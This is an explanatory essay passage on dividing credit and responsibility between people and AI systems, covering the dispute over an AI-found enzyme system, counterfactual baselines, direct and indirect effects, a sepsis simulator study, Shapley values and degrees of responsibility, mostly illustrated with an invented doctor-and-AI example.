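The remaining reading of the status quo, in which someone else does the same thing later, is central to a 2026 dispute over a biological discovery. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents running on its Claude model had found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, from viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene lies next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA, similar in layout to the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

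About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had unpublished work on "essentially the same finding". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that he said the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system.

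Both statements can be true, and they lead to different credit because they concern different outcomes. If the outcome is that somebody notices the repeats, and Mestre's account is right, the Copenhagen team had already brought it about and Claude's credit is 0. If the outcome is that other biologists can read about the repeats and use them, Claude's agents brought it about first. Their credit is then for the time saved:

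credit for being early = value per year of having the result × years until someone else would have published it

If the Copenhagen team would have published in 2027, the agents' work saved biologists about a year. That year could be worth a lot if the system becomes a useful tool and very little if it doesn't, so the first term is unknown too.

Other teams may shorten the wait, because the relevant date is when the first rival would have published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that many in the field know about these systems, though they may know about the enzymes without having noticed the repeats. If four teams worked independently, each with the same chance of publishing every month and an average wait of four years, the first publication would come after about one year on average. Credit for being early therefore shrinks as a field becomes more crowded, even if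 the discovery is just as hard to make.

This calculation assumes that the Copenhagen team's work did not influence Claude's. The team had used Claude for code and drafts, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the team had shared its research with the model. Mestre raised the concern that such information could have been used to train later models. If it was, Claude might not have made its discovery without the Copenhagen team. The team would then have contributed to the discovery, and its work could not independently show what would have happened without Claude. Anthropic denies training Claude on user transcripts and says its biologists have no access to them. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and, as Recul reports, says he can't demonstrate that the company took his work. On the public evidence,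 it is reasonable to assume that the two findings are independent, but this has not been proven.

He thinks people and earlier knowledge probably guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. The status-quo baseline can't test this, because it removes Anthropic's scientists and Claude together. Some evidence comes from the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, in which Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues state that session transcripts show Claude recognizing the unusual repeats while it examined the DNA directly. In the later analysis, people chose the direction while Claude wrote and ran the code. The transcripts help show who noticed the repeats within the project, but not how soon another team would have published them.

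That date is now hard to establish. Anthropic's announcement may lead the Copenhagen team to publish sooner to claim priority, or to change its plans because the result is no longer new, so the date its paper appears won't show when it would have appeared otherwise. Dated dissertation drafts, a submission schedule or correspondence with a journal from before the announcement would be better evidence. Drafts that already described the repeats and the partner gene would suggest a short wait, but if they described only the enzyme, the wait could have been much longer.

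## Whether the other party may respond when one is removed

In the invented example, the doctor reads the AI's recommendation before prescribing. If we remove the advice but keep every prescription as it was, the same 85 patients recover and the AI's credit is 85 − 85 = 0. If the doctor instead decides again without the advice, 65 patients recover and the credit is 85 − 65 = 20. Both figures compare the joint outcome with a day on which the AI gave no advice, but only the second accounts for how the doctor would respond to its absence.

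Statisticians call the 20 a total effect and the 0 a direct effect. A total effect includes everything that follows from a change, including the choices other people make because of it. A direct effect is what remains when those choices stay as they were, and an indirect effect is one that passes through them. The AI's direct effect is 0 because the patients never learn what it recommended, but its advice can still be useful by changing other people's choices.

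Sometimes both kinds of effect are present. Suppose the AI also prints a sheet for each patient showing that a computer has reviewed the case. All the patients finish the course of pills, but without the sheet one in five would stop early and not recover.

| Recoveries | Doctor prescribes without advice | Doctor prescribes with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients get no sheet | 52 | 68 |
| Patients get the sheet | 65 | 85 |

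The AI's total effect is now 85 − 52 = 33 recoveries. Better prescriptions add 16 if patients have no sheet and 20 if they have one. The sheet adds 13 if the doctor has no advice and 17 if the doctor has it. We can split the total as 16 + 17 or as 20 + 13, depending on which change we count first. Measuring each change separately from the starting point gives only 16 + 13 = 29, because 4 recoveries need both a better prescription and a finished course. A hospital could estimate all four numbers by randomizing the sheet and the advice separately.

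### The same choice under each baseline

Every baseline removes or replaces something, and somebody else may then act differently. The unchecked-AI row in the table includes the added assumption that the AI's designers retrain it on the doctor's corrections, and that without those corrections it would be right for 76 of the next 100 patients instead of 80.

| Baseline | What changes | Who might respond | Credit if they act as before | Credit if they respond |
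|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The AI gives no advice | Doctor | 0 | 20 |
| Unchecked AI | The doctor reviews nothing | AI, after retraining | 5 | 9 |
| Random action | The AI gives random advice | Doctor | 0 | 44 |
| Status quo | Neither the doctor nor the AI acts | Other hospital staff | 65 | 15 |

In the last row, the other staff either leave the patients untreated, as they did when the doctor and the AI were working, or respond by applying the standard protocol. Their response lowers the credit because they then treat the patients in place of the doctor and the AI. In the other rows, a response raises the credit because the remaining party does worse without the other's help.

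"Keeping the other party fixed" can mean keeping its responses the same or only its way of responding. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models in which the first writes out its reasoning and the second uses it to answer a mathematics problem. They measure the first model's contribution by removing that model and having the second answer the problem alone. The second model's way of responding stays the same, but its answer can change. In some pairings the second model did better alone, so the first model's contribution was negative.

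Li and colleagues do not define a matching comparison for the answering model, because removing that model would leave no answer to score. Instead, they train the model on a mixture of the joint result and its own solo result. Removing the doctor raises the same difficulty, and the unchecked-AI baseline avoids it only by assuming that the hospital carries out unreviewed recommendations.

A hospital deciding whether to keep the AI should use a baseline in which the doctor responds to its removal, since a real doctor would. Keeping the prescriptions fixed suits a narrower question, such as whether the printed sheet helps patients by itself.

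### Sequential aristocrat utility

Ordinary aristocrat utility redraws one party's action and leaves everyone else's as it was, so it gives the AI 0 whenever its advice works only through the doctor. Deshmukh and colleagues designed their sequential version for teams whose members act in a fixed order and see what earlier members did. It keeps earlier actions fixed and lets later members respond:

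credit of a party = expected result given the earlier actions and this party's action − expected result given the earlier actions alone

The first term averages over how later parties might respond to the action this party took. The subtracted term also averages over the other actions this party might have taken and the later responses to each.

The credit splits neatly if the result is additive, meaning that each party's action contributes its own amount, whatever the others do. The contributions of earlier parties appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves two parts:

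- The direct part is the contribution of the party's action minus the average contribution of its usual choices.
- The indirect part is the change in what later parties can be expected to contribute, compared with the average over this party's usual choices.

Suppose an AI controls an infusion pump and starts fluid A half of the time and fluid B the other half. Fluid A adds 10 points to the patient's health score and fluid B adds 4. A doctor sees which fluid is running and decides whether to order intensive monitoring, which adds 20 points. The doctor orders it for 90% of patients on A and 40% of patients on B.

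| AI's choice | Points from the fluid | Expected points from monitoring | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 13 | 20 |

If the AI starts fluid A, its credit is 28 − 20 = 8. The direct part is 10 − 7 = 3 and the indirect part is 18 − 13 = 5, so most of the AI's credit comes from the monitoring ordered by the doctor. Ordinary aristocrat utility would give the AI only the direct part, 3.

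If the doctor then orders monitoring, the total is 30 and the doctor's credit is 30 − 28 = 2. The two credits add up to 10, the difference between the actual result and the average of 20. They always add up to this difference because each party's credit is measured from the result expected just before it acts. But the first 20 points remain unassigned, and the AI gets most of the credit for the doctor's predictable response.

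To estimate these credits, Deshmukh and colleagues fit a regression to recorded runs, which gives each action's contribution. They then have the later programs act again from the same point and use the regression to predict the results. Programs are easy to rerun this way, but a doctor can't give dozens of fresh answers to one case.

The additive split fails when actions matter only in combination, as with two drugs that work only together. Deshmukh and colleagues tested an extreme case with a game in which two players each choose one of four actions, and the second player sees the first one's choice. They win a point if both choices are even or both are odd, and lose a point otherwise. A regression with a separate term for each player's action explained 18% of the variation in new results. Adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64% and cut the average squared error in the second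 player's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. The general formula still applies, but the credit no longer separates into a direct and an indirect part.

Another test used games in which every credit could be calculated exactly. Leaving out the indirect part did no harm when later players hardly reacted to earlier ones, but it made teams learn less well when the reactions were strong. The full method trained teams better than giving every player the team's result when there were ten players, but slightly worse when there were two. For one doctor and one AI, separate credits may therefore be more useful for explaining a result than for training.

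### A failed treatment in a sepsis simulator

A doctor and an AI often treat the same patient over many rounds, and each treatment changes the patient's condition in the next round. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues study this in *Agent-Specific Effects* (2024) with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and glucose) and a 20% chance of having diabetes, which affects glucose. Treatment can be any combination of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation, or none of them, which gives eight options.

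In each round, the AI recommends a treatment. The clinician, also a program, either lets the recommendation go ahead (a "no-op") or overrides it with another treatment. They succeed if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital earlier. The researchers trained the clinician on the simulator's true probabilities. They trained the AI on a version that overstates how well antibiotics work and understates how well blood-pressure drugs work, so the clinician has a reason to override it.

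*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines one simulated treatment that failed. At step 10, the clinician accepted a recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation. An override that replaced ventilation with a blood-pressure drug would have given an 82% chance of success. That figure is a total effect, because both parties could have chosen differently in later rounds. The researchers split it by adding a scenario in which the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but both parties then act as they would have after the override.

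| Treatment at step 10 | Later choices by clinician and AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As they actually were | 0 |
| Original | As they would have been after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | As they would have been after the override | 0.820 |

Changing only the later choices raises the chance of success by 0.374, or 46% of the total effect. Changing the treatment as well adds another 0.446, which is the part that runs through the patient's state. In general:

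total effect = effect through later choices − reverse effect through the patient's state

The reverse effect is the change from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, −0.446, so subtracting it adds 0.446. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the reverse effect because two parts that are both measured from what actually happened need not add up to the total. In the example of the printed sheet, 16 and 13 did not add up to 33, and the parts did not add up in a simulated delivery game either. Changing the treatment first and the later choices afterwards would also give two parts that add up to the total, but their sizes could differ from those in the first split.

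The override's benefit would have been 0.82. Nearly half of that depends on the clinician and the AI making different choices later, so only the rest can be treated as the medical benefit of a better drug at step 10.

### Effects through one party, and trust in the AI

We may also want to know how much of an effect runs through the clinician alone. *Agent-Specific Effects* defines this with three histories. Suppose the question is what would have happened if the AI had recommended something else:

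- In the actual history, everything happens as it did.
- In the alternative history, the AI makes the other recommendation and everyone responds.
- In the mixed history, the AI's recommendations are the actual ones, but the clinician acts as in the alternative history.

The clinician-specific effect is the result of the mixed history minus the result of the actual one. An older method, the path-specific effect, uses only two histories by having the clinician respond to an AI whose later recommendations never change. This can miss real influence, for example when a clinician ignores the advice but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different recommendation could change the patient's condition and so cause the clinician to take over, but a path-specific effect that blocks the recommendation's influence on the patient's condition is always 0. If that influence is not blocked,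 the effect through a clinician who never overrides anything can wrongly be nonzero.

Triantafyllou and colleagues varied how much the simulated clinician trusted the AI, with higher trust meaning fewer overrides. At each level they searched 100 failed treatments for single actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, and found 9,197. As trust rose, less of the effect of the AI's actions ran through the clinician, with none at full trust, and more of the effect of the clinician's actions ran through the AI. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, changing only the clinician's later choices would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.75 for nearly 40% of the AI actions in the sample.

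A better recommendation may therefore look valuable mainly because it would have prompted a different response from the clinician. These percentages don't describe medical care in general, because the sample contains only failures that one different action would probably have prevented. The simulated clinician also trusts the AI equally in every situation, whereas a real one may trust it with routine patients and overrule it with unusual ones.

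The separate effects through the clinician and through the AI also do not add up to their joint effect, with gaps of up to 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the joint effect completely by using the Shapley value, which averages each party's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parties can be added. For the failed treatment, this method attributes about 0.22 of the 0.374 to the AI's later responses and about 0.16 to the clinician's.

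### What each party could have known

The clinician at step 10 may have been able to predict how the drug would affect the patient, but not how the AI would respond in later rounds, especially if the software was new. In that case, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest not blaming the clinician for the effects of the AI's responses. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice instead of all of it. The causal effect of the override is still 0.82, since a clinician's ignorance doesn't change what the override would have done.

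The requirement of Qi, Schölkopf and Jin that an AI should always consider asking for help is a standard of knowledge too. In their test on chest X-rays, a stronger image classifier stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI, which passed on only the images it was unsure about. The arrangement made 158 errors:

| Error | Number | Who is responsible in their framework |
|---|---|---|
| AI asked, and the doctor was wrong | 2 | Doctor |
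| AI did not ask, and the doctor would also have been wrong | 83 | AI and the designer of the asking rule |
| AI did not ask, and the doctor would have been right | 73 | AI and the designer of the asking rule |

The AI and the designer are responsible for 156 errors, but only 73 of these would have been avoided if the doctor had decided every case. The other 83 are counted because of the standard of knowledge. The comparison must also let the doctor respond, because the doctor made no decision that could be kept fixed for an image the AI never passed on. In repeated decisions, each party would also have to foresee how the other might react. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave that case to future research.

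In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied how people judge such cases. Fifty participants watched a simulated person and an AI share the driving on 16 trips to work, all of which ended late. The person knew about closed roads and the AI knew about traffic jams. At some point in each trip, the person chose who would drive the rest of the way. To find out what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, the researchers reran the rest of the simulated drive with the other driver in control.

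The trips came in pairs that looked the same but differed in whether the other choice would have got the person to work on time. On average, participants rated the person about 6 points out of 100 more responsible when it would have. The 95% interval ran from slightly below 0 to 14, so this is weak evidence. A model that combined the simulated result with how likely the person was to make the other choice, given what they knew, correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the person. Time spent driving predicted the ratings of the AI much better than a counterfactual model did (correlations of 0.96 and 0.64). Participants may therefore have judged the person partly by what would have happened otherwise, but the AI mostly by how much it drove. However, the ratings of the AI varied little between trips, and individual participants differed widely.

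### What the data cannot settle

A trial that withholds advice at random can estimate the average total effect without a detailed model of how the clinician thinks. Splitting that effect over several rounds is harder because it involves situations no trial can arrange. In the middle row of the sepsis table, for example, the clinician responds to a drug that the patient never received. To split the effect, researchers need a causal model, a set of equations for how each choice and each state of the patient depends on what came before and on chance.

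Several such models may fit even unlimited data. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and a patient dies after taking drug A. Drug B would not have saved this patient if the same patients respond to both drugs, but it would have if it cures exactly the patients drug A doesn't. A randomized trial would show a 50% cure rate for each drug in both cases. Statisticians call the counterfactual "not identifiable" because the data don't determine it.

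Triantafyllou and colleagues make it identifiable with an assumption called noise monotonicity. For each outcome, the assumption requires an order of possible values, such as worst to best, and a single scale of luck. On any given treatment, a luckier patient never does worse than a less lucky one. In the two-drug example, this means the same half of patients survive on either drug, so drug B would not have saved the patient. Real patients may not be like this, since someone who reacts badly to one drug may do well on another. Observed data can't refute the assumption, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce the probabilities of any decision process of this kind.

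They tested the effect of assuming a wrong order in a game whose true causal model they knew. Some wrong orders caused large errors, although reversing the correct order caused only small ones. The true model of the sepsis simulator is unknown, so they repeated that analysis with five other orders, and the trends with trust persisted. This is stronger evidence for the general pattern than for the exact split of 0.374 and 0.446 for one patient.

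The methods also assume that no hidden factor affects both a decision and the result. In practice, a doctor may override the AI after noticing that a patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests. If such patients often die, a model fitted to the charts may wrongly estimate that overriding the AI raises the risk of death, and the doctor may get negative credit for the override.

When the assumptions are doubtful, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single number, although the parts may then not add up to the total. For the patient who died after taking drug A, the chance that drug B would have worked could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

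## Dividing the credit, and when the verdict reverses

The AI adds 20 recoveries to what the doctor achieves alone, and the doctor adds 5 to what the AI achieves unchecked. These marginal contributions account for only 25 of the 85 recoveries. Of the other 60, 58 are overdetermined, meaning the patients would still recover if either party were removed. The remaining 2 are uncounted because the doctor's 5 is net of the 2 spoiled cases.

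When an outcome would have happened even if any one contributor had been absent, a counterfactual baseline gives none of them credit. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on measuring the impact of charitable work, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. The world would still have had calculus if only one of them had lived, so each has a marginal contribution of 0.

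Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total benefit. In another of the essay's examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project needs both gifts, so each donor can claim all 15 units. This double counting can lead to bad decisions. Alice and Bob could have produced 20 units by funding two separate $1,000 projects worth 10 units each, but a donor who wants the largest marginal contribution prefers the joint project, where they can claim 15 units instead of 10.

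### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives some credit for overdetermined outcomes. It is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a party decisive. For each of the 58 patients, removing either the doctor or the AI makes the other decisive, so *N* is 1 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Adding the patients for whom only one of them was right gives the doctor 7 + 29 = 36 and the AI 20 + 29 = 49.

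These figures happen to add up to 85, but degrees of responsibility often don't add up to the outcome. In the 6–5 election, six voters each have a degree of 1 for the same victory. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both score 1, although the second voter shares the victory with 99 others.

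The degree also depends on how much of the process the model includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's is 1, because the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it. That situation is strange because it requires a perfect throw to miss, and if one rules it out, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.

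The same question arises when a doctor writes the right prescription before opening an AI's recommendation, which is also right. The AI is then in Billy's position because its answer came too late to affect the prescription. A hospital that logs the time of each step could reduce the AI's responsibility for such patients to 0, but the log would not change either party's marginal contribution.

### The Shapley value for two parties

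The Shapley value, the average of a party's marginal contributions over all orders of joining, always divides the whole amount. A doctor and an AI can join in only two orders, so the formula is short:

doctor's credit = ½ [*v*(doctor) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(AI)]

AI's credit = ½ [*v*(AI) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(doctor)]

Here *v* is the number of recoveries with the named parties present. If "neither" means a treatment drawn at random, the doctor gets ½ (55 + 5) = 30 and the AI gets ½ (70 + 20) = 45. These shares add up to 75, the number of recoveries beyond the 10 that random treatment would produce.

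The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value with everyone present minus the value with nobody present.
- Symmetry: two parties that would make the same difference in every situation get the same credit.
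- Nullity: a party that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Linearity: if one combines two outcomes, such as this week's recoveries and next week's, each party's credits combine in the same way.

Many writers set the value with nobody present to 0, but Beechey and colleagues note that some use a fixed baseline value instead. The random-action and status-quo baselines can supply this value.

The proof breaks a joint result into simple pieces, and with two parties there are only three. Starting from 10 random recoveries, the doctor alone adds 55 and the AI alone adds 70. If these gains were independent, the two together would reach 135 recoveries, but they reach 85, so the third piece is an overlap of −50. Nullity and efficiency assign the 55 to the doctor and the 70 to the AI, and symmetry divides the overlap equally, −25 each. By linearity, the pieces can be added, so the doctor gets 55 −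 25 = 30 and the AI gets 70 − 25 = 45.

Dividing the overlap equally is a rule of fairness, and observing the patients could not confirm or refute it. Averaging over both orders of joining removes any reason to wait in order to gain credit, so it is useful even when one order never occurs, as when the AI always advises before the doctor decides. If credit followed the actual order of arrival, Alice could wait until Bob had paid his $1,000 and then claim all 15 units for her own gift.

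Participants of different sizes can also have equal Shapley values. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 seats where two parties hold 49 each, a third holds 2, and passing a law takes a majority. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do it alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the 11–0 election, the Shapley value gives each voter 1/11 of the credit for the victory, while each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

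*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blame. In its example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so his restraint would change almost nothing and his individual blame is close to 0. Yet as a group, the fishermen could have saved the fish. The paper therefore first calculates the group's blame, from how much coordination would have helped and how burdensome it would have been, and then divides that blame among the members.

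Cooper (1968) argues that a group's responsibility can't always be divided. A stew may owe its flavour to the way its ingredients combine, with no ingredient supplying a definite part. Anyone who accepts this for a doctor and an AI would reject efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the whole. Lewontin makes a similar objection to dividing credit for a wall between the bricklayer and the man who mixes the mortar.

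A published "Shapley" credit may not be an average over the orders in which contributors could join. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes training teams of AI agents with an approximation of the Shapley value. It credits a worker agent with the team's reward minus the reward without that agent, which is a single marginal contribution. If two workers independently find the right answer, both get 0, just as Newton and Leibniz would for calculus.

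### Five verdicts on the same recoveries

In every row of the table, the doctor alone achieves 65 recoveries and the pair achieves 85. The first two rows credit one party with its marginal contribution and the other with the rest of the 85, so they count from zero recoveries.

| Comparison | Recoveries with neither | Recoveries, AI alone | Doctor's credit | AI's credit | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
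| Human-alone baseline, remainder to the doctor | 0 | 80 | 65 | 20 | Doctor |
| Unchecked-AI baseline, remainder to the AI | 0 | 80 | 5 | 80 | AI |
| Shapley value, random treatment | 10 | 80 | 30 | 45 | AI |
| Shapley value, standard protocol | 70 | 80 | 0 | 15 | AI |
| Shapley value, no treatment unless the doctor acts | 20 | 20 | 55 | 10 | Doctor |

The human-alone and unchecked-AI rows give opposite verdicts because each assigns the whole overlap to the party it keeps. The rows correspond to the two orders in which the doctor and the AI can join, and averaging them gives the Shapley value counted from zero, which is 35 for the doctor and 50 for the AI. The degree of responsibility gives 36 and 49. The figures differ by 1 because the Shapley value counts the two spoiled cases against the doctor, while the degree of responsibility ignores them because they are not recoveries.

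This contradiction doesn't always arise. The party that joins first gets more credit if its result alone is more than halfway from the value with neither party to the value with both. Counting from zero, halfway is 42.5, and both the doctor's 65 and the AI's 80 exceed it, so whoever joins first gets more credit. Counting from the protocol, halfway is 77.5, which only the AI exceeds. The AI then gets more credit in either order, by 20 to −5 if the doctor joins first and by 10 to 5 if the AI does.

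### What can change who is ahead

Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives a simple rule:

doctor's credit − AI's credit = *v*(doctor) − *v*(AI)

The value with neither party and the value with both cancel out, so the AI is ahead by 80 − 65 = 15 recoveries whether we count from random treatment or from the protocol. Raising the zero point by 10 recoveries lowers each party's credit by 5 and leaves the gap unchanged.

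The choice of baseline can still change the impression a report gives. The doctor gets 40% of the credit when the baseline is random treatment and 0% when it is the protocol. If the AI's choices take effect unless someone stops them, the value with neither party is 80, and the doctor's credit falls to −5 while the AI's is 10. A reader might conclude that the doctor had become useless or even harmful, although the doctor treated the same patients in the same way in all three cases.

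The order reverses only if the baseline changes what one of the parties achieves alone. In the last row of the table, the pharmacy does nothing without the doctor's approval, so the AI alone achieves 20 recoveries instead of 80, and the doctor is ahead by 65 − 20 = 45. This drop causes the reversal, not the lack of treatment when neither party acts. If the pharmacy carried out unreviewed recommendations but left patients untreated when there was no recommendation, there would still be 20 recoveries with neither party, but the AI would be ahead, with 40 to the doctor's 25.

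A broader definition of "alone" can have a similar effect. If the doctor can phone a specialist and reach 77 recoveries without the AI, the AI's lead shrinks from 15 to 3. If more help brought the total above 80, the doctor would take the lead. If the doctor had lost skill and could cure only 55 patients alone, the AI's lead would grow to 25.

To rank the doctor and the AI by this measure, a hospital only needs to compare how each performs alone. It needs the joint result and the zero point only to calculate how much credit each gets. This makes the ranking easier to measure, but nothing the two do together can affect it.

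The rule holds only for two parties, and how many parties to count is another choice. *Shapley values* gives an invented example in which an Indian state's vaccination programme reaches 500,000 more people because a charity sends reminders. If the government counts as one party, the charity's credit is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's credit is about 45,000.

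In the invented hospital, regrouping the parties can change who gets more credit. Suppose the AI consists of two programs, one that reads the chart and one that picks the drug, and neither is useful without the other. The doctor and the two programs can join in six orders. Compared with random treatment, the doctor adds 55 recoveries in the four orders where at least one program is still missing when the doctor joins, and 5 in the two where both have already joined. The doctor's average is 38.3, which leaves 36.7 for the two programs together. The doctor now gets more credit than the AI, although every patient received the same drug as before.

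Chockler and Halpern's measure has the same weakness. In the 11–0 election, treating ten of the voters as a single variable raises the remaining voter's degree of responsibility from 1/6 to 1/2.

### The same problem in explaining predictions

Researchers who explain the output of machine-learning models face the same dependence on a reference point. They treat the model's inputs as the parties and divide the prediction among them. A model usually needs a value for every input, so they must decide what an absent input means. They can substitute a fixed value, draw values from other cases or retrain the model without the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, observe that these methods give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Shapley's proof identifies one division for each set of values *v*, but it doesn't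 determine which set to use.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of baseline can affect the division of credit. A model multiplies two inputs, *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, and both inputs are 1, so the prediction is 1. If an absent input takes the value 0, neither input alone raises the prediction above 0, because 1 × 0 = 0, and each gets half of the credit. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so that the first input is 1 even when absent, the second input gets all the credit.

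Sarpong and Commey obtain the 0 and 1 with integrated gradients, a related method that follows the prediction as the inputs move gradually from the reference point to their actual values. The Shapley formula gives the same answer, as the two-party rule shows. The prediction with neither input present is 0 from both reference points, but changing the reference point raises what the second input achieves alone from 0 × 1 = 0 to 1 × 1 = 1. The pharmacy's approval rule similarly changes what the AI can achieve without the doctor.

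Even the way a variable is coded can change the credit it gets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, with zero as the reference value for each. Being male gets a credit of 0 if men are coded as 0 but −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model and its prediction are the same. Using the average person as the reference point removes this discrepancy, but the average gender is then half male and half female, a value that never occurs in the data.

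Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the reference point to suit the question. When someone is refused a loan, the reference point can match the applicant in everything they can't change, such as age, so the explanation covers only what they could do differently. By the same reasoning, a hospital that would otherwise follow its protocol should use a baseline of 70 recoveries, and one that would otherwise have to turn patients away should use a baseline of 20.

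A carefully chosen method may still not help the people who read the figures. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version improved the analysts' performance, but the explanations made them more confident in their decisions.

### Whether a fair share measures steering

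The Shapley value can credit someone who has no influence on the decisions. With random treatment as the baseline, a doctor who could treat 65 patients correctly alone but signs every AI recommendation unread gets ½ (55 + 0) = 27.5 recoveries. That is only slightly less than the 30 credited to the doctor who reads the charts. All 27.5 come from the ordering in which the doctor joins before the AI, so the credit reflects what the doctor could have done without the AI.

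The AI can likewise gain credit from the doctor's work. If a better doctor corrected all 20 of the AI's mistakes without spoiling anything it got right, 100 patients would recover. The doctor's credit would rise from 30 to 37.5, and the AI's from 45 to 52.5. As long as the results each would get working alone stay the same, each party gets half the credit for any improvement in the joint result, whoever made it.

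Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) show in *It Pays to Brag?* that fair credit can reward bad choices. They consider work that someone could complete in several ways, such as a theorem with more than one proof. They prove that the four axioms allow only the Shapley value of the route taken, so credit can't depend on the other routes. Suppose a doctor can adopt an AI's complete plan, which cures 90 patients with no contribution from the doctor, or use their own plan, which cures 5. Fair credit gives the doctor 0 for the AI's plan and 5 for their own. A doctor who wanted credit would choose the plan that cures 5, even though choosing the plan is where the doctor influences the outcome.

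Doron-Arad and Mossel give an example of a rule that would remove this incentive. It divides the result equally among everyone who could have contributed by some route. The doctor would then get 45 for adopting the AI's plan and 2.5 for using their own. But this rule breaks the linearity axiom, and an equal split doesn't show who did what.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it only divides the values it is given, so if those values describe steering, the shares will too. Doron-Arad and Mossel also note that their theorem still allows the values themselves to be defined using counterfactuals. For the doctor who signs recommendations without reading them, "doctor present" could mean that the doctor signs whatever arrives. With no recommendation to sign, nobody gets treatment and 20 patients recover. If the pharmacy carries out unsigned recommendations, 80 recover with the AI alone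 and 80 with the pair. The Shapley value is then 0 for the doctor and 60 for the AI, which correctly reflects that the AI chose the drugs.

This works only if the values don't count merely being necessary as a contribution. If the pharmacy requires a signature, the AI alone also achieves 20, and the Shapley value gives each party 30. The doctor gets half of the credit just for being able to allow or block treatment. To remove that half, we could compare only situations in which every patient gets some treatment, chosen at random when there is no recommendation. The doctor's credit would again be 0, and the AI's would be 70. The reply therefore succeeds, but its success depends mostly on which situations we compare, and the Shapley formula doesn't determine that choice.

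Another approach is to examine how the two parties arrived at the result. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) broke the goals in 638 records of people working with language models into specific requirements and traced who had shaped each one. The models accounted for only 11–26% of the contribution to shaping goals, but for substantially more of the detailed requirements. Similarly, a doctor might decide that a patient should be treated at home while the AI works out the drugs and doses. Crediting each with a share of the recoveries wouldn't show this division of labour. The people involved may not see it clearly either. When Kim and colleagues showed participants this kind of analysis, the participants changed their ratings of who had contributed what by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale.

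## Studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together

Real courts and clinics have to estimate totals like those given in the invented example, often without having let the AI decide alone. The Dane County bail trial is a good test of how much can be learned from an experiment under those conditions.

### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The formula, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release. In each case, the judge had an even chance of seeing the assessment. The same judge decided cases with and without it, so differences between judges can't explain the results.

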